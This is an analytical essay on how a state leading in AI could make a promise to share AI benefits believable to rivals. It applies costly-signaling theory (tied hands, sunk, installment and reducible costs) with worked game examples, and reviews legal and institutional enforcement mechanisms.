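# Tying hands or sinking costs: how a leading AI state could make a promise to share benefits believable

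## Why rivals doubt a leading AI state's promise to share

A state that leads in artificial intelligence may promise to share the benefits with other states, as money, access to its AI models or the technology itself. The leader usually makes such a sharing promise in exchange for other states accepting its rise, which they could otherwise slow or make more dangerous. The rival, meaning the state that has to choose between accepting the lead and resisting it, therefore gives something up now, while the leader shares later, after it has collected the benefits. By then the rival has little left to withhold, and the leader may be far stronger than when it made the promise.

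Scholars of international relations have long asked how a state can make this kind of promise believable. Their usual answer is a costly signal, an act that conveys a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take it. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between signals that make breaking a promise costly later and signals that impose costs up front, whether or not the state keeps its promise. How well either kind works depends on what the leader is offering and what the rival doubts.

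### What a leader could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts that help other countries get the economic and wider social gains from AI, and get them sooner. It sorts the options by the stage of AI production at which the sharing happens. A leader can share the inputs to AI development: computing power (compute), data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train a model. It can share access to finished systems through ordinary applications, through an API (an interface that lets outside software query a model on the developer's own machines), or by releasing a model openly. Or it can share money, for instance a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue, through cash transfers, equity or an international fund.

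These forms differ in how easily the leader can take them back, which matters a good deal to a rival. A developer can cut off API access within minutes, but it cannot recall a model once the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, are on foreign servers. Money already paid into a foreign treasury is also fairly safe, but the leader can withhold next year's instalment. Delivered chips keep working, but they age, and the recipient will want the next generation.

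Dennis and colleagues find three groups of motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Some advocates want to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries and spread the gains from automation. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, the ability to build, adopt and regulate AI without undue foreign control. The third group is geopolitical. A leading state may share to draw others into common safety standards, ease a competitive race, strengthen collective security (for example by spreading defensive cyber tools), or win partners. A promise to share with a rival belongs mostly to this third group. The rival will know this, and a leader that shares out of self-interest has a reason to stop when its interests change.

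A later definition adds a safety condition. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, describe benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities is one of the framework's three pillars, alongside redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills. The condition is reasonable, since a model that helps to design drugs may also help to design weapons. But it gives the leader a standing reason to share less, and a rival that receives a weakened model cannot easily tell whether the leader weakened it out of caution or greed.

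### Why a leader would offer, and where benefits become power

A leading state might offer to share benefits to discourage its rival from racing. A state that expects to get nothing from second place has a strong reason to race, and in a race both sides may take more safety risks than they should. Dennis and colleagues argue that a promised share makes losing the race less damaging. If the rival believes the promise, it may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking the share than by risking a winner-takes-all race.

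Besides racing, a frightened rival might sabotage data centres or go to war before the leader's advantage becomes overwhelming. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this danger for the United States. It notes that the risk of preventive action may rise even if the advantage that adversaries fear is technically impossible, because adversaries act on what they perceive. The paper considers a promise not to use AI to threaten the survival of other states, whereas a promise to share addresses the fear of poverty and dependence. Sharing makes second place more bearable, but a promise to share does not by itself assure the rival that it would be safe there.

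A leading state also needs partners while it builds its lead. Dennis and colleagues point out that US restrictions on exporting AI chip technology to China have required coordination with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the chip supply chain is international. Sharing benefits is one way to keep such suppliers cooperating. Dennis and colleagues also consider a scenario in which the United States is extremely dominant and might offer competitor states restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their fundamental economic and security interests will survive. They expect this to raise greater political and security difficulties than sharing with friendly states.

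The leader will not readily offer anything that lets the rival catch up. In some formal models of AI competition, which Dennis and colleagues cite, sharing technology can make a race worse because a laggard that has moved closer to the leader has a better chance of winning, and may enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Benefit sharing differs from power sharing in that it leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Cash, medicines, and monitored access to a model one or two generations old would all normally count as benefit sharing. The leader shares power when it hands over the weights of its best model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how it deploys its systems. The distinction is not sharp, because a very large payment that the leader cannot take back will also buy the recipient power.

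The leader can share benefits or power. Sharing benefits reduces its lead only slightly, but the recipient then depends on the leader's willingness to keep providing them. Sharing power would give the recipient some means of enforcing the rest of the bargain, which is why the leader is reluctant to do it. If the leader asks a rival to close down its most advanced AI programme, the rival may well find benefits alone insufficient, because it would be giving up power in return for income.

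### Two separate doubts

Even if the leader makes a generous offer, the rival may not know whether the leader is sincere. A sincere leader would prefer to share even when free not to, while an insincere one would keep everything once it safely could. Both gain if the rival stands aside, so both will make the same promise, and the rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of leader it faces. This information problem would disappear if the rival knew the leader's intentions.

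The rival may also doubt that the leader will still have reason to share once it is dominant. Even if the officials who make the promise mean it, and the rival knows this, both sides can foresee that a dominant leader will have the power to stop sharing and a strong motive to do so. A deal that both want then fails because nothing will hold the stronger side to it. This is a commitment problem, and Robert Powell argued in 2006 that shifting power can drive states into conflict through such problems even when they have complete information about each other.

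A signal may show that the present government is sincere without binding later ones. Suppose a leading state spends an enormous sum this year on power stations and data centres in poorer countries, and that no government intent on keeping everything would have spent it. The rival can conclude that the present government is sincere. But the money is already spent, so it does not change what a later government would save by halting deliveries.

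A rival that distrusts a leading state's motives can still believe its promise to share benefits when the state has placed assets with a third party that it will forfeit if it stops sharing. This works only while the state cannot take the assets back and would lose more by forfeiting them than it could gain by stopping. Under those conditions, even a greedy state would keep sharing, so the rival does not need to judge its motives.

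Patell and Guest make the same distinction for promises of restraint. A state can convey information about what it wants, or it can change its own options so that it has no incentive to break its word. They add that a signal that solves the information problem often also reduces the incentive to break the promise, because it gives the sender a reputation to lose. Both points apply to a promise to share, but the temptation is different. A leader that breaks a promise to share saves money and keeps an advantage, whereas one that breaks a promise of restraint may permanently remove a rival.

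They also describe two difficulties that powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, would make worse. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's conduct while others can constrain it may be weak evidence of how it will act once they cannot. The second is that penalties that look heavy today may look trivial after rapid economic growth. But growth would also make a promised payment of a fixed amount easier to afford. If the leader has instead promised a percentage of its gains, the payment grows with its wealth, and so does the amount it could save by defaulting.

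The type shift problem is that intentions change, because governments change and because power may alter the people who hold it. A promise to share is more vulnerable to this than a promise not to attack. A new government can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but a promise to share requires it and every later government to continue sharing the benefits.

### How a promise to share differs from a promise not to attack

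A leading AI state can break a promise to share slowly and in part, because sharing takes repeated deliveries, whereas a breach of a promise not to attack is usually obvious. The leader can deliver late, send an older model than the recipient expected, attach new conditions, or define profits so that there is less to divide. Each step may have an innocent explanation, such as a budget crisis or a real worry about misuse. The rival has to decide when these disappointments amount to a broken promise, and other states that might help punish the leader may not agree on when that happened.

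Each delivery gives the rival new, tangible evidence, so if the leader breaks its promise gradually, the rival may see deliveries shrink while it still has time to respond. But if it gave up its own AI programme in exchange for the promise, it may have little to restart. Dennis and colleagues warn of a similar danger for low- and middle-income countries, which could end up more vulnerable and dependent than before if they plan around the benefits and leading states then renege. Early deliveries are also weak evidence about later ones, because the leader makes them while it still needs partners, when even an insincere leader would probably deliver.

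The stakes also differ. Patell and Guest are concerned with "trampling", the use of AI-enabled dominance to undermine another country's survival. A rival that loses its promised share loses income and technology but normally survives, so it can tolerate more doubt about sharing than about survival before resistance becomes worth the risk. But breaking a promise to share probably also draws a lighter punishment. A state that would become an outcast after a war of conquest may face almost no penalty for a late transfer. A sharing promise is also worth little unless the rival believes in the leader's restraint, since a leader free to coerce the recipient can take back what it gave.

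### How large the lead is in late 2026

The United States leads China, its nearest rival, by months in publicly available models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared American models with the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December 2026. Kimi scored 337 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

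The figure swings with each release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. In October, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another of the same firm's ratings, ahead of several American flagship models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

Other measures show a longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI, using data through December 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

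The gap between American and Chinese AI looks smaller in percentages than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart in Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. The two measures are compatible, because a few points at the top of a scale can take months to gain. Still, a Chinese official who reads the percentages may see less reason to accept American leadership than an American official who reads the months would expect.

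All these comparisons use models that are available to outsiders. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A rival government cannot easily test those models, so it is unsure how far ahead the leader is, as well as what the leader wants.

On any of these measures, the lead is far short of a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The hypothesis that AI could give any state such an advantage is disputed. Some writers hold that sole possession of powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest think this is far from clear, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to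 hold.

Uncertainty about whether dominance is possible helps a promise of restraint, because an adversary that doubts it needs less reassurance to refrain from war. The uncertainty does less for a promise to share, because a leader can stop a payment or switch off an API without dominating every other state. It only has to be able to do without the states it is paying, and a much smaller lead might be enough for that.

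## Fearon's two kinds of costly signal

The theory of costly signals was developed around threats. A state that would fight for a border province wants its rivals to believe it would, but a state that would give way wants them to believe the same thing, and both make similar threats. A leading AI state that promises to share benefits has a similar problem. The theory needs some adjustment before it fits a promise, and the original game is the easiest place to see where.

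Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for leaders to make themselves believed. They can tie their hands by creating a cost that they will suffer later if they do not follow through. The standard case is an audience cost, the penalty that voters, legislators or foreign governments impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment. A pure tied-hands signal costs nothing unless someone challenges the state and it backs down. Leaders can also sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. A pure sunk cost does not change the later decision, because the money is gone whether the state fights or backs down.

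Quek (2020) recounts in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that the economist Michael Spence drew a similar distinction for markets in the 1970s. A job applicant can pay for an education, whose cost does not depend on how the employer responds. A seller can instead offer a contract whose terms depend on how good the product turns out to be.

### The game and two small cases

Fearon models both signals as moves in a game with three steps. A defender holds something of value, such as territory, and only the defender knows its resolve, meaning whether it would fight to keep the territory. The defender chooses a signal of size m, which may be zero. A challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender either fights or backs down.

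To illustrate the signals with invented numbers, suppose the territory is worth 20 to a resolved defender and 6 to an unresolved one, and that the two types are equally common. A war costs each side 5, and each side wins half the time. A resolved defender therefore expects 5 from a war (half of 20, minus 5), which is better than the 0 it gets by backing down. An unresolved defender expects −2, so it would rather back down. Four in five challengers also value the territory at 6, so they want to challenge only a defender that is likely to back down. The rest value it at 20 and challenge whatever the defender does.

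Without any signal, even the ordinary challengers try to take the territory, because half of all defenders will give it up without a fight. Every resolved defender therefore ends up at war.

Now suppose the defender ties its hands. It publicly pledges never to give up the territory, and would lose 3 in votes and reputation if it backed down. An unresolved defender now prefers war, at −2, to backing down, at −3. Ordinary challengers can see that either type would fight, so they stay away. Determined challengers still come, but both types fight them, so neither ever backs down and loses the 3. An unresolved defender keeps the territory four times in five and fights an unwanted war one time in five, for an average of 4.4. A resolved defender averages 17.

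If the defender can only sink costs, for example by paying for military exercises far from the border, an unresolved defender will still back down when challenged. The signal can help only if it costs more than an unresolved defender would gain by copying it. That gain is 4.8 on average (four-fifths of 6), because copying would keep the ordinary challengers away. If the signal costs m = 5, the resolved defender pays for it and gets 12 on average, while the unresolved defender doesn't pay and loses the territory.

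| | No signal | Tying hands (m = 3) | Sinking costs (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved defender's average | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Unresolved defender's average | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Average over both types | 2.5 | 10.7 | 6 |
| Chance of war | 50% | 20% | 10% |

In the sunk-cost case, the two types of defender act differently, so the challenger learns which one it faces. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. In the tied-hands case, called a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same signal, so the challenger learns nothing about the defender's type but stays away because either type would fight.

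### Why nobody bluffs, and why tied hands pay better

Fearon proves two main results about games of this kind. The first is that leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning that they do not take on a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge.

With tied hands, a weak pledge fails as a bluff because a resolved defender, which expects to keep its word, loses nothing by making a stronger one. Suppose backing down from a weak pledge would leave a defender at −1. An unresolved defender would prefer that to war at −2, so its pledge would be a bluff. But a resolved defender would have had no reason to pledge so little, so the challenger can take the weak pledge as a sign that the defender is unresolved. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) uses this inference of Fearon's to explain why bluffing becomes an all-or-nothing gamble. The unresolved defender has to either stay silent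 or commit itself fully, in which case it is no longer bluffing.

With sunk costs, a resolved defender can outspend an unresolved one that imitates it. Suppose defenders usually signaled resolve by spending 4. An unresolved defender would gain 0.8 by spending the same amount in the hope of being believed. Challengers would then start to doubt the signal, and the resolved defender, which has far more at stake, would do better to spend a little more and remove the doubt.

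This depends on the sender being free to choose the size of the signal. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through a game with a signal of fixed size and finds that some bluffing can survive. The prize is worth 10, and the signal costs a weak state more than a strong one. If it costs a weak state 11, that state never bluffs, because even an uncontested victory would leave it worse off than doing nothing. If it costs 7, the weak state sometimes bluffs. The signal is still useful in that case, because the opponent resists with probability 3/20, compared with 1/2 without a costly signal, and the chance of war falls by the same proportion.

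States do seem to bluff in practice. Fearon finds this puzzling because the inference that rules out bluffing in his model looks sensible, yet it does not seem to operate in every historical case. The no-bluffing result holds only under the model's assumptions, so a rival that uses it to judge an AI promise is relying on those assumptions.

The second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The table shows both effects. A defender that ties its hands incurs no cost from the signal if it stands firm, whereas one that sinks costs incurs them every time. Unlike sinking costs, tying hands also protects an unresolved defender.

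The extra wars come from that same protection. An unresolved defender that has tied its hands will fight a determined challenger, even though it would have preferred to give way. Slantchev calls this "war with regret" and argues that it can still be a reasonable gamble. A weak state that sees a two-in-three chance that its opponent is weak may rationally commit itself, knowing that it has a one-in-three chance of a war it does not want. With sunk costs, the unresolved defender can always back down, so only resolved defenders fight.

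Tying hands is not necessarily the better choice for every purpose, because the result assumes that a leader can create audience costs as large as needed. Fearon doubted this for commitments that last many years. Leaders and circumstances change, so a penalty that one leader would face in a crisis may not apply to a successor. In passages that Yoder quotes, Fearon suggests that sunk-cost signals may then be "the only feasible options". A promise to share the benefits of AI is a long-term commitment of this kind.

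### Most real acts mix the two

Fearon offered the two kinds as ideal types and acknowledged that pure examples are rare. Mobilization, the usual example of a sunk cost, also ties the state's hands. Calling up an army costs money whatever happens next, but it also makes the state more likely to win if war comes, so fighting becomes more attractive compared with backing down. This effect doesn't depend on voters or allies punishing a retreat.

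Fearon concedes the point in a footnote, and Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, built a model around it. In that model, states that care little about the disputed territory do not mobilize, those that care a good deal mobilize and attack, and those that care most mobilize so heavily that the opponent gives up. War is therefore most likely in the middle of the range. In earlier models, the chance of war rose steadily with what a state stood to gain from fighting. Unlike a public pledge, mobilization can also weaken the opponent's commitment to fight.

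Some of Fearon's results do not survive this change. One is the absence of bluffing, as Martin (2010) points out in *International Institutions*. Martin also describes tying hands as a form of commitment and sinking costs as a form of information, a distinction that is useful for promises. In the territorial example, the public pledge made both types willing to fight, so the challenger could not learn from it which type it faced. The military exercises revealed the type but made neither type more willing to fight. Sinking costs thus addresses a rival's doubt about the leader's sincerity, and tying hands addresses its doubt about what the leader will do once dominant.

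Joining an institution can partly tie a state's hands and partly sink costs. Martin models a state that decides whether to join a body such as the World Trade Organization. An existing member then decides whether to cooperate with it. The state is either reliable or unreliable, and it can cheat once the member cooperates. The institution punishes cheating, but often not heavily enough to deter every cheat.

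Suppose a reliable newcomer gets 8 from honest cooperation and an unreliable one gets 3. Either would get 10 from cheating, but the institution can fine a cheat 4, which leaves 6. The fine keeps the reliable state honest (8 against 6) but not the unreliable one (3 against 6). Since joining is free, both join, and the existing member has to guess which kind of state it is dealing with.

An entry fee of 7 changes this. The reliable state still gains 1 by joining, but the unreliable one would lose 1 by joining to cheat, so it stays out. The fee has to be between 6 and 8. Above 8, even the reliable state refuses to join, and below 6, the unreliable one gains by joining to cheat. The fee is a sunk cost, and it separates the two types only because the fine has already reduced what a cheat can gain. Without the fine, cheating would bring 10, so any fee high enough to deter the unreliable state would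 deter the reliable one too.

Martin's reliable state would cheat without the institution, so it is less virtuous than a sincere AI leader. But the case shows that a modest penalty and a modest upfront cost can be enough together when neither would be enough alone.

### Quek's four kinds of cost

Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the cost comes and whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Sunk costs come before the outcome and are fixed, while tied-hands costs come afterwards and depend on what the sender does. Quek noticed that a cost can also come early and depend on later conduct, or come late and be fixed, which makes four kinds of signal.

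Installment costs come later and do not depend on how the state behaves. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while running it is an installment cost that the United States takes on for years ahead. The running costs can easily exceed the building costs. Special storage for the weapons at existing European airbases cost $384 million in total, and Quek estimates that maintaining the weapons at a single base costs about $260 million a year.

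A sender incurs reducible costs immediately but can offset them later by doing what it said it would do. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, pays for them at once but benefits from them only if it goes to war. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation did little to help the United States win a war, but it would have reduced the harm from one, which made the threat of war more believable.

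A promise to share AI benefits could use a signal of each kind.

| | The cost is the same whatever the leader does | The cost depends on whether the leader keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader pays now** | Sunk cost: it builds power stations for data centres in other countries and gives them away | Reducible cost: it places bonds with a neutral bank, which returns them only if the promised deliveries arrive |
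| **The leader pays later** | Installment cost: it signs a contract it cannot cancel to maintain those power stations for twenty years | Tied hands: it publicly pledges a fixed share of its AI revenue, and voters or allies punish it if it defaults |

The bonds are a returnable deposit, which the leader pays now and gets back only if it keeps the promise. A leader could also take on a reducible cost without a bank, by building secure data centres abroad that are good for little except serving its own models to foreign users. It would recover its money only by serving those users.

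A single act often carries several kinds of cost. If the leader opens a power station abroad and pledges on television to supply AI services for twenty years, it has sunk the cost of construction, taken on the cost of upkeep and risked embarrassment if it breaks the pledge. Quek argues that such combinations may explain why governments sometimes persuade one another with gestures that seem too small to prove much.

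Installment costs need care when the promise is to share. Quek separates costs that the sender cannot escape from those it could stop paying, and notes that the second kind creates its own commitment problem. An annual payment to a foreign treasury is usually of the second kind. If the leader can cancel the payment, announcing it does not make the promise to share more believable, because the announcement is only another promise to share. The twenty-year maintenance contract belongs in the table only if the leader cannot get out of it.

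CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in 2023. Its examples include public pledges to test AI models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), continued verification of AI systems (installment costs) and spending on models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs). These acts might show that a government takes safety seriously, but none shows that it will share what it earns. CSET defines costly signals in general as those whose sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits tied hands well, but a sender bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word.

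### From a threat to a promise

A state never has to carry out a threat that works. If a challenger ignores the threat, the state is tempted to do nothing, to avoid the losses of fighting. A leading AI state that promises to share benefits has to deliver them even when the promise works, and it is tempted to keep them for itself.

Yoder observes that a state's growing power makes its threats easier to believe, because it will be more willing to fight next year than it is now. But that growth also makes its friendly gestures harder to believe, which is the power shift problem again. Yoder adds that most known signals of peaceful intent, such as cutting an army, leave even an honest sender more exposed to attack. That objection is weaker for a sharing promise if the leader signals with money, and stronger if it signals by handing over technology that others could use against it.

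Patell and Guest reverse Fearon's game to study a promise of restraint, and their version can also model a promise to share. The leader knows whether it is sincere, but the rival has only an estimate. The leader chooses a signal of size m, and the rival sees it and either accepts the lead or resists. The game ends if the rival resists. If it accepts, the leader becomes dominant and then keeps or breaks its promise.

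If the rival resists, each side loses c in the conflict or race that follows. If the rival accepts and the leader keeps its promise, both sides get 0 before any signaling costs. This baseline already includes the benefits the leader hands over. If the leader breaks its promise, the rival loses L, an insincere leader gains G, and a sincere leader gains nothing. The example from here on uses c = 10, G = 100 and L = 50. The signal changes the leader's payoffs as follows.

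| Signal by an insincere leader | Rival resists | Leader breaks its promise | Leader keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −c | G − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −c − m | G − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −c | G − m | −m |
| Returnable deposit | −c − m | G − m | 0 |
| *Rival's result, for any signal* | −c | −L | 0 |

For a sincere leader, G becomes 0 and everything else stays the same. All four signals cost a leader that breaks its promise the same amount, m. A leader that keeps its promise still pays sunk and installment costs, but pays nothing for tied hands or a deposit. If the rival resists despite the signal, a sunk cost is already gone, whereas the installments never fall due. Patell and Guest treat the deposit as lost too, but a sharing agreement could return it, since the leader has not broken its promise.

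G and L stand for different things when the promise is to share. In the original, G is what an aggressive state gains by using its dominance to threaten another state's survival, and L is what the victim loses. Here G is the value of the money, access and technology that the leader withholds, and L is what the rival loses by having stood aside for nothing. Resistance may also stop well short of war, which would make c much smaller.

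The assumption that the leader is sincere is also stronger than before. Sharing uses up resources every year, so a leader would gain by stopping unless it values the sharing at least as much as the resources it uses. Some governments may value sharing that much when the share is small, but fewer will when it is large.

The two games also differ in which type has more to gain from being believed. In the territorial example, the resolved defender had more to gain because it valued the territory at 20, while the unresolved defender valued it at 6. In the promise game, the insincere leader has more to gain. If the rival accepts the lead, both types of leader avoid a loss of 10, but the insincere one can also go on to take 100.

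Finally, the game assumes that L is larger than c, so a rival would rather resist the leader's rise than accept it and be cheated. That might be false for a promise to share benefits, because the rival's survival is not normally at stake. A rival that loses more by resisting than by being cheated will accept the leader's rise whether or not it believes the promise. The example sets L at five times c, so the rival's choice can depend on whether it believes the promise.

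## The case for tying hands

A leader ties its hands by giving others the means and the motive to penalise it if it stops sharing. The practice is very old. Dan Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) describes how Greek city-states swore oaths to one another in the fifth century BCE. During the Peloponnesian Wars, when oaths were not enough, they exchanged hostages whom each side could kill if the other broke the peace.

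A city that held hostages could rely on an enemy it didn't trust. A leading AI state that ties its hands would offer its rivals a similar assurance. The state gives up nothing beyond the share itself if it keeps its promise. If the penalty for default is large enough, even an insincere state will keep its promise, so its rivals don't need to know what it wants.

### How large the penalty has to be

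Patell and Guest solve the tying-hands game by starting from the leader's last decision. Suppose the rival has accepted the lead and the leader is now dominant. A sincere leader keeps the promise, because breaking it would gain nothing and incur the penalty m. An insincere leader gets G − m by breaking the promise and 0 by keeping it. With G at 100, as in the running example, it prefers to break the promise only when m is below 100.

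| Penalty (m) | Insincere leader's result if it breaks the promise | Result if it keeps the promise | What it does | Rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Breaks it | −50 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | Breaks it | −50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Keeps it | 0 |
| 120 | −20 | 0 | Keeps it | 0 |

At exactly 100 the insincere leader is indifferent, and the solution assumes that it then keeps its word.

A rival that sees a penalty of 100 expects either type of leader to share. It gets 0 by accepting the lead and −10 by resisting, so it accepts. If a leader refuses to tie its hands, the rival infers that the leader means to cheat, and resists. The leader then loses 10, so both types prefer to tie their hands. In this pooling equilibrium, both types signal and keep the promise, so neither incurs the penalty. The equilibrium exists if and only if m is at least G.

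A large enough penalty also protects the rival against a change of government. Patell and Guest show that tied hands can fail to reassure a rival if a sincere leader may later turn insincere, but this is a problem only if the penalty is smaller than the later government's temptation to default. With a penalty of 100, a new government that would like to keep everything would still gain nothing by defaulting. This works only if the new government also faces the penalty, and Fearon doubted that it would face audience costs.

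### Why the rival learns nothing about motives

If only sincere leaders tied their hands, the rival could tell them from insincere ones, but this cannot happen in the basic game. The rival would accept every leader with tied hands and resist every other, so an insincere leader would lose 10 by staying silent. With a penalty of 60, it could copy the signal, break the promise and gain 40. With a penalty of 150, it could copy the signal, keep the promise and get 0. Both are better than losing 10, so an insincere leader will copy the signal whatever the size of the penalty. There is therefore no separating equilibrium, and tying hands works by giving leaders a reason to keep the promise rather than by revealing which leaders are sincere.

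Patell and Guest find that the types can separate under an additional assumption. An aggressive state may think it dangerous to leave its advantage unused, because the rival could develop powerful AI in the meantime. If r is the loss it expects from this, an insincere leader gets −r by keeping the promise. It will refuse to tie its hands if it would rather face resistance, with a payoff of −c, than either keep or break the promise. This requires m to be at least G + c (110 in the example) and r to be at least c (10).

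For instance, suppose the penalty is 120 and r is 15. An insincere leader loses 20 if it ties its hands and then breaks the promise, 15 if it ties them and keeps the promise, and 10 if it refuses and meets resistance. It therefore refuses, while a sincere leader, which does not fear these losses, accepts the penalty.

In the original game, r comes from leaving a rival alone. If the promise is to share, r also includes the danger that the shared benefits help the rival catch up. This danger is greater for chips or model weights than for cash. A binding promise to hand over technology might therefore reveal more about a leader's motives than a binding promise of money. But a sincere leader may also fear this danger, and would then refuse to make the promise too.

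Separation is not necessarily the better outcome, because the rival then resists the insincere leader and each side loses 10. If both types accept a penalty of 100, the rival does not resist either type.

### When the penalty is too small

Now suppose the leader can arrange a penalty of only 60. An insincere leader will break its promise and still gain 40 overall. Both types are willing to take on the penalty, so the rival learns nothing from it. If the rival thinks the leader is insincere with probability q, it expects to lose q × L by accepting the lead, compared with c by resisting. It accepts only if q is at most c/L, which is 10/50, or 20%. The rival would have applied the same test if the leader had promised nothing, so in this game a penalty of 60 has no effect.

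This result depends on every insincere leader facing the same temptation. Suppose the rival puts the chance of insincerity at 30%, and thinks that half of insincere leaders would gain 50 by cheating and the other half would gain 100. Without a penalty, the rival expects to lose 15 by accepting the lead (a 30% chance of losing 50), so it resists. A penalty of 60 deters the leaders who would gain only 50. This cuts the chance of being cheated to 15% and the expected loss to 7.5, so the rival accepts. A moderate penalty can therefore be useful when the rival's doubts are moderate.

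A leader that promises to share can also reduce its temptation to break the promise by promising a smaller share. G is only what the leader withholds, so it cannot exceed the value of the share, whereas a promise of restraint does not limit the gains from domination. A leader that can arrange a penalty of only 60 could promise a share worth 60 and be believed. However, a smaller share gives the rival less reason to stand aside.

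Because a leader can break only part of its promise, the penalty also has to fit the size of the breach. A leader that withholds 30 gains 30, so the penalty should be at least 30. If voters and allies would react only to a complete default, the leader can gradually reduce its deliveries without penalty.

### Who would impose the penalty

In the model, the penalty is fixed once the leader has chosen it. In practice the leader may be able to remove the penalty before breaking the promise, so it deters the leader no more than the loss from removing it would. Suppose a leader would lose 100 by defaulting while a law is in force, but would lose only 15, in political terms, by repealing the law. An insincere leader would repeal the law and then stop sharing, losing 15 instead of 100.

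The main instruments for tying a leader's hands differ in who imposes the penalty and in how the leader could escape it.

| Instrument | Who imposes the penalty | How the leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Voters, legislators and foreign governments | Argue that circumstances have changed, or leave the decision to a successor |
| Statute that funds the share automatically every year | Courts, and legislators who oppose repeal | Repeal the statute, or withhold the money despite it |
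| Treaty | The other parties, which can suspend their own obligations | Give notice and withdraw |
| Law requiring the legislature's consent to withdrawal | The legislature, and perhaps the courts | Win the vote, or remain a party and stop delivering |
| Contract enforceable in foreign courts | Foreign judges, who can order the seizure of assets | Keep assets out of reach, or forbid domestic companies to perform the contract |

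A pledge depends on people who can find out if the government breaks it and can do something about it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing executives are important determinants of audience costs. A government that controls its press and cannot lose office would therefore find it harder to tie its hands this way.

Statutes matter particularly in the United States because private companies earn most of the money from AI, and the government would need a tax or a licence condition to collect the share before passing it on. An automatic appropriation would continue payments each year without a new vote, so opponents would need a majority to stop them. But Congress can repeal its own laws, and a president may decline to spend the money. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration keep withholding about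 $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved.

Treaties have been easy to leave. In Trump's second term, the United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change, UNESCO and dozens of other agreements and bodies, according to the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026). The country formally withdrew from the World Health Organization in January 2026.

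A legislature can make it harder to leave an agreement. In 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes an act allowing it. It is uncertain whether the courts would enforce such a law. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge by members of Congress to President Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan.

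Patell and Guest propose a similar check on promises of restraint, under which the president would have to consult Congress before a first strike. They warn that presidents have interpreted existing limits narrowly. The Obama administration held that its 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", which the War Powers Resolution limits to 60 days. A government that had promised to share its "profits" or its "advanced models" could dispute those words in the same way. A consent rule also suits restraint better than sharing, because legislators can block an attack by withholding consent, but a leader can stop deliveries without leaving the treaty.

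A leading state can sign contracts that let foreign courts settle disputes. Many governments sell bonds under New York or English law and waive part of their immunity from lawsuits. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, some creditors refused a reduced repayment and sued in New York. The court barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it paid these creditors too. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled in 2016. It had strong reasons to settle because it wanted to borrow abroad again, but a dominant AI state might have no such need.

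An AI company could also sign supply contracts with foreign governments directly. It could not plead sovereign immunity, and it probably has foreign assets that a court could seize. But its own government could ban the exports, and contracts often excuse a party from doing what its government has made illegal.

Another option is a penalty that starts by default. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any participant report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, after which sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for penalties that follow automatically from a first strike. For a sharing promise, a missed delivery would trigger the penalty, and the leader might lose its trade privileges in the recipient states.

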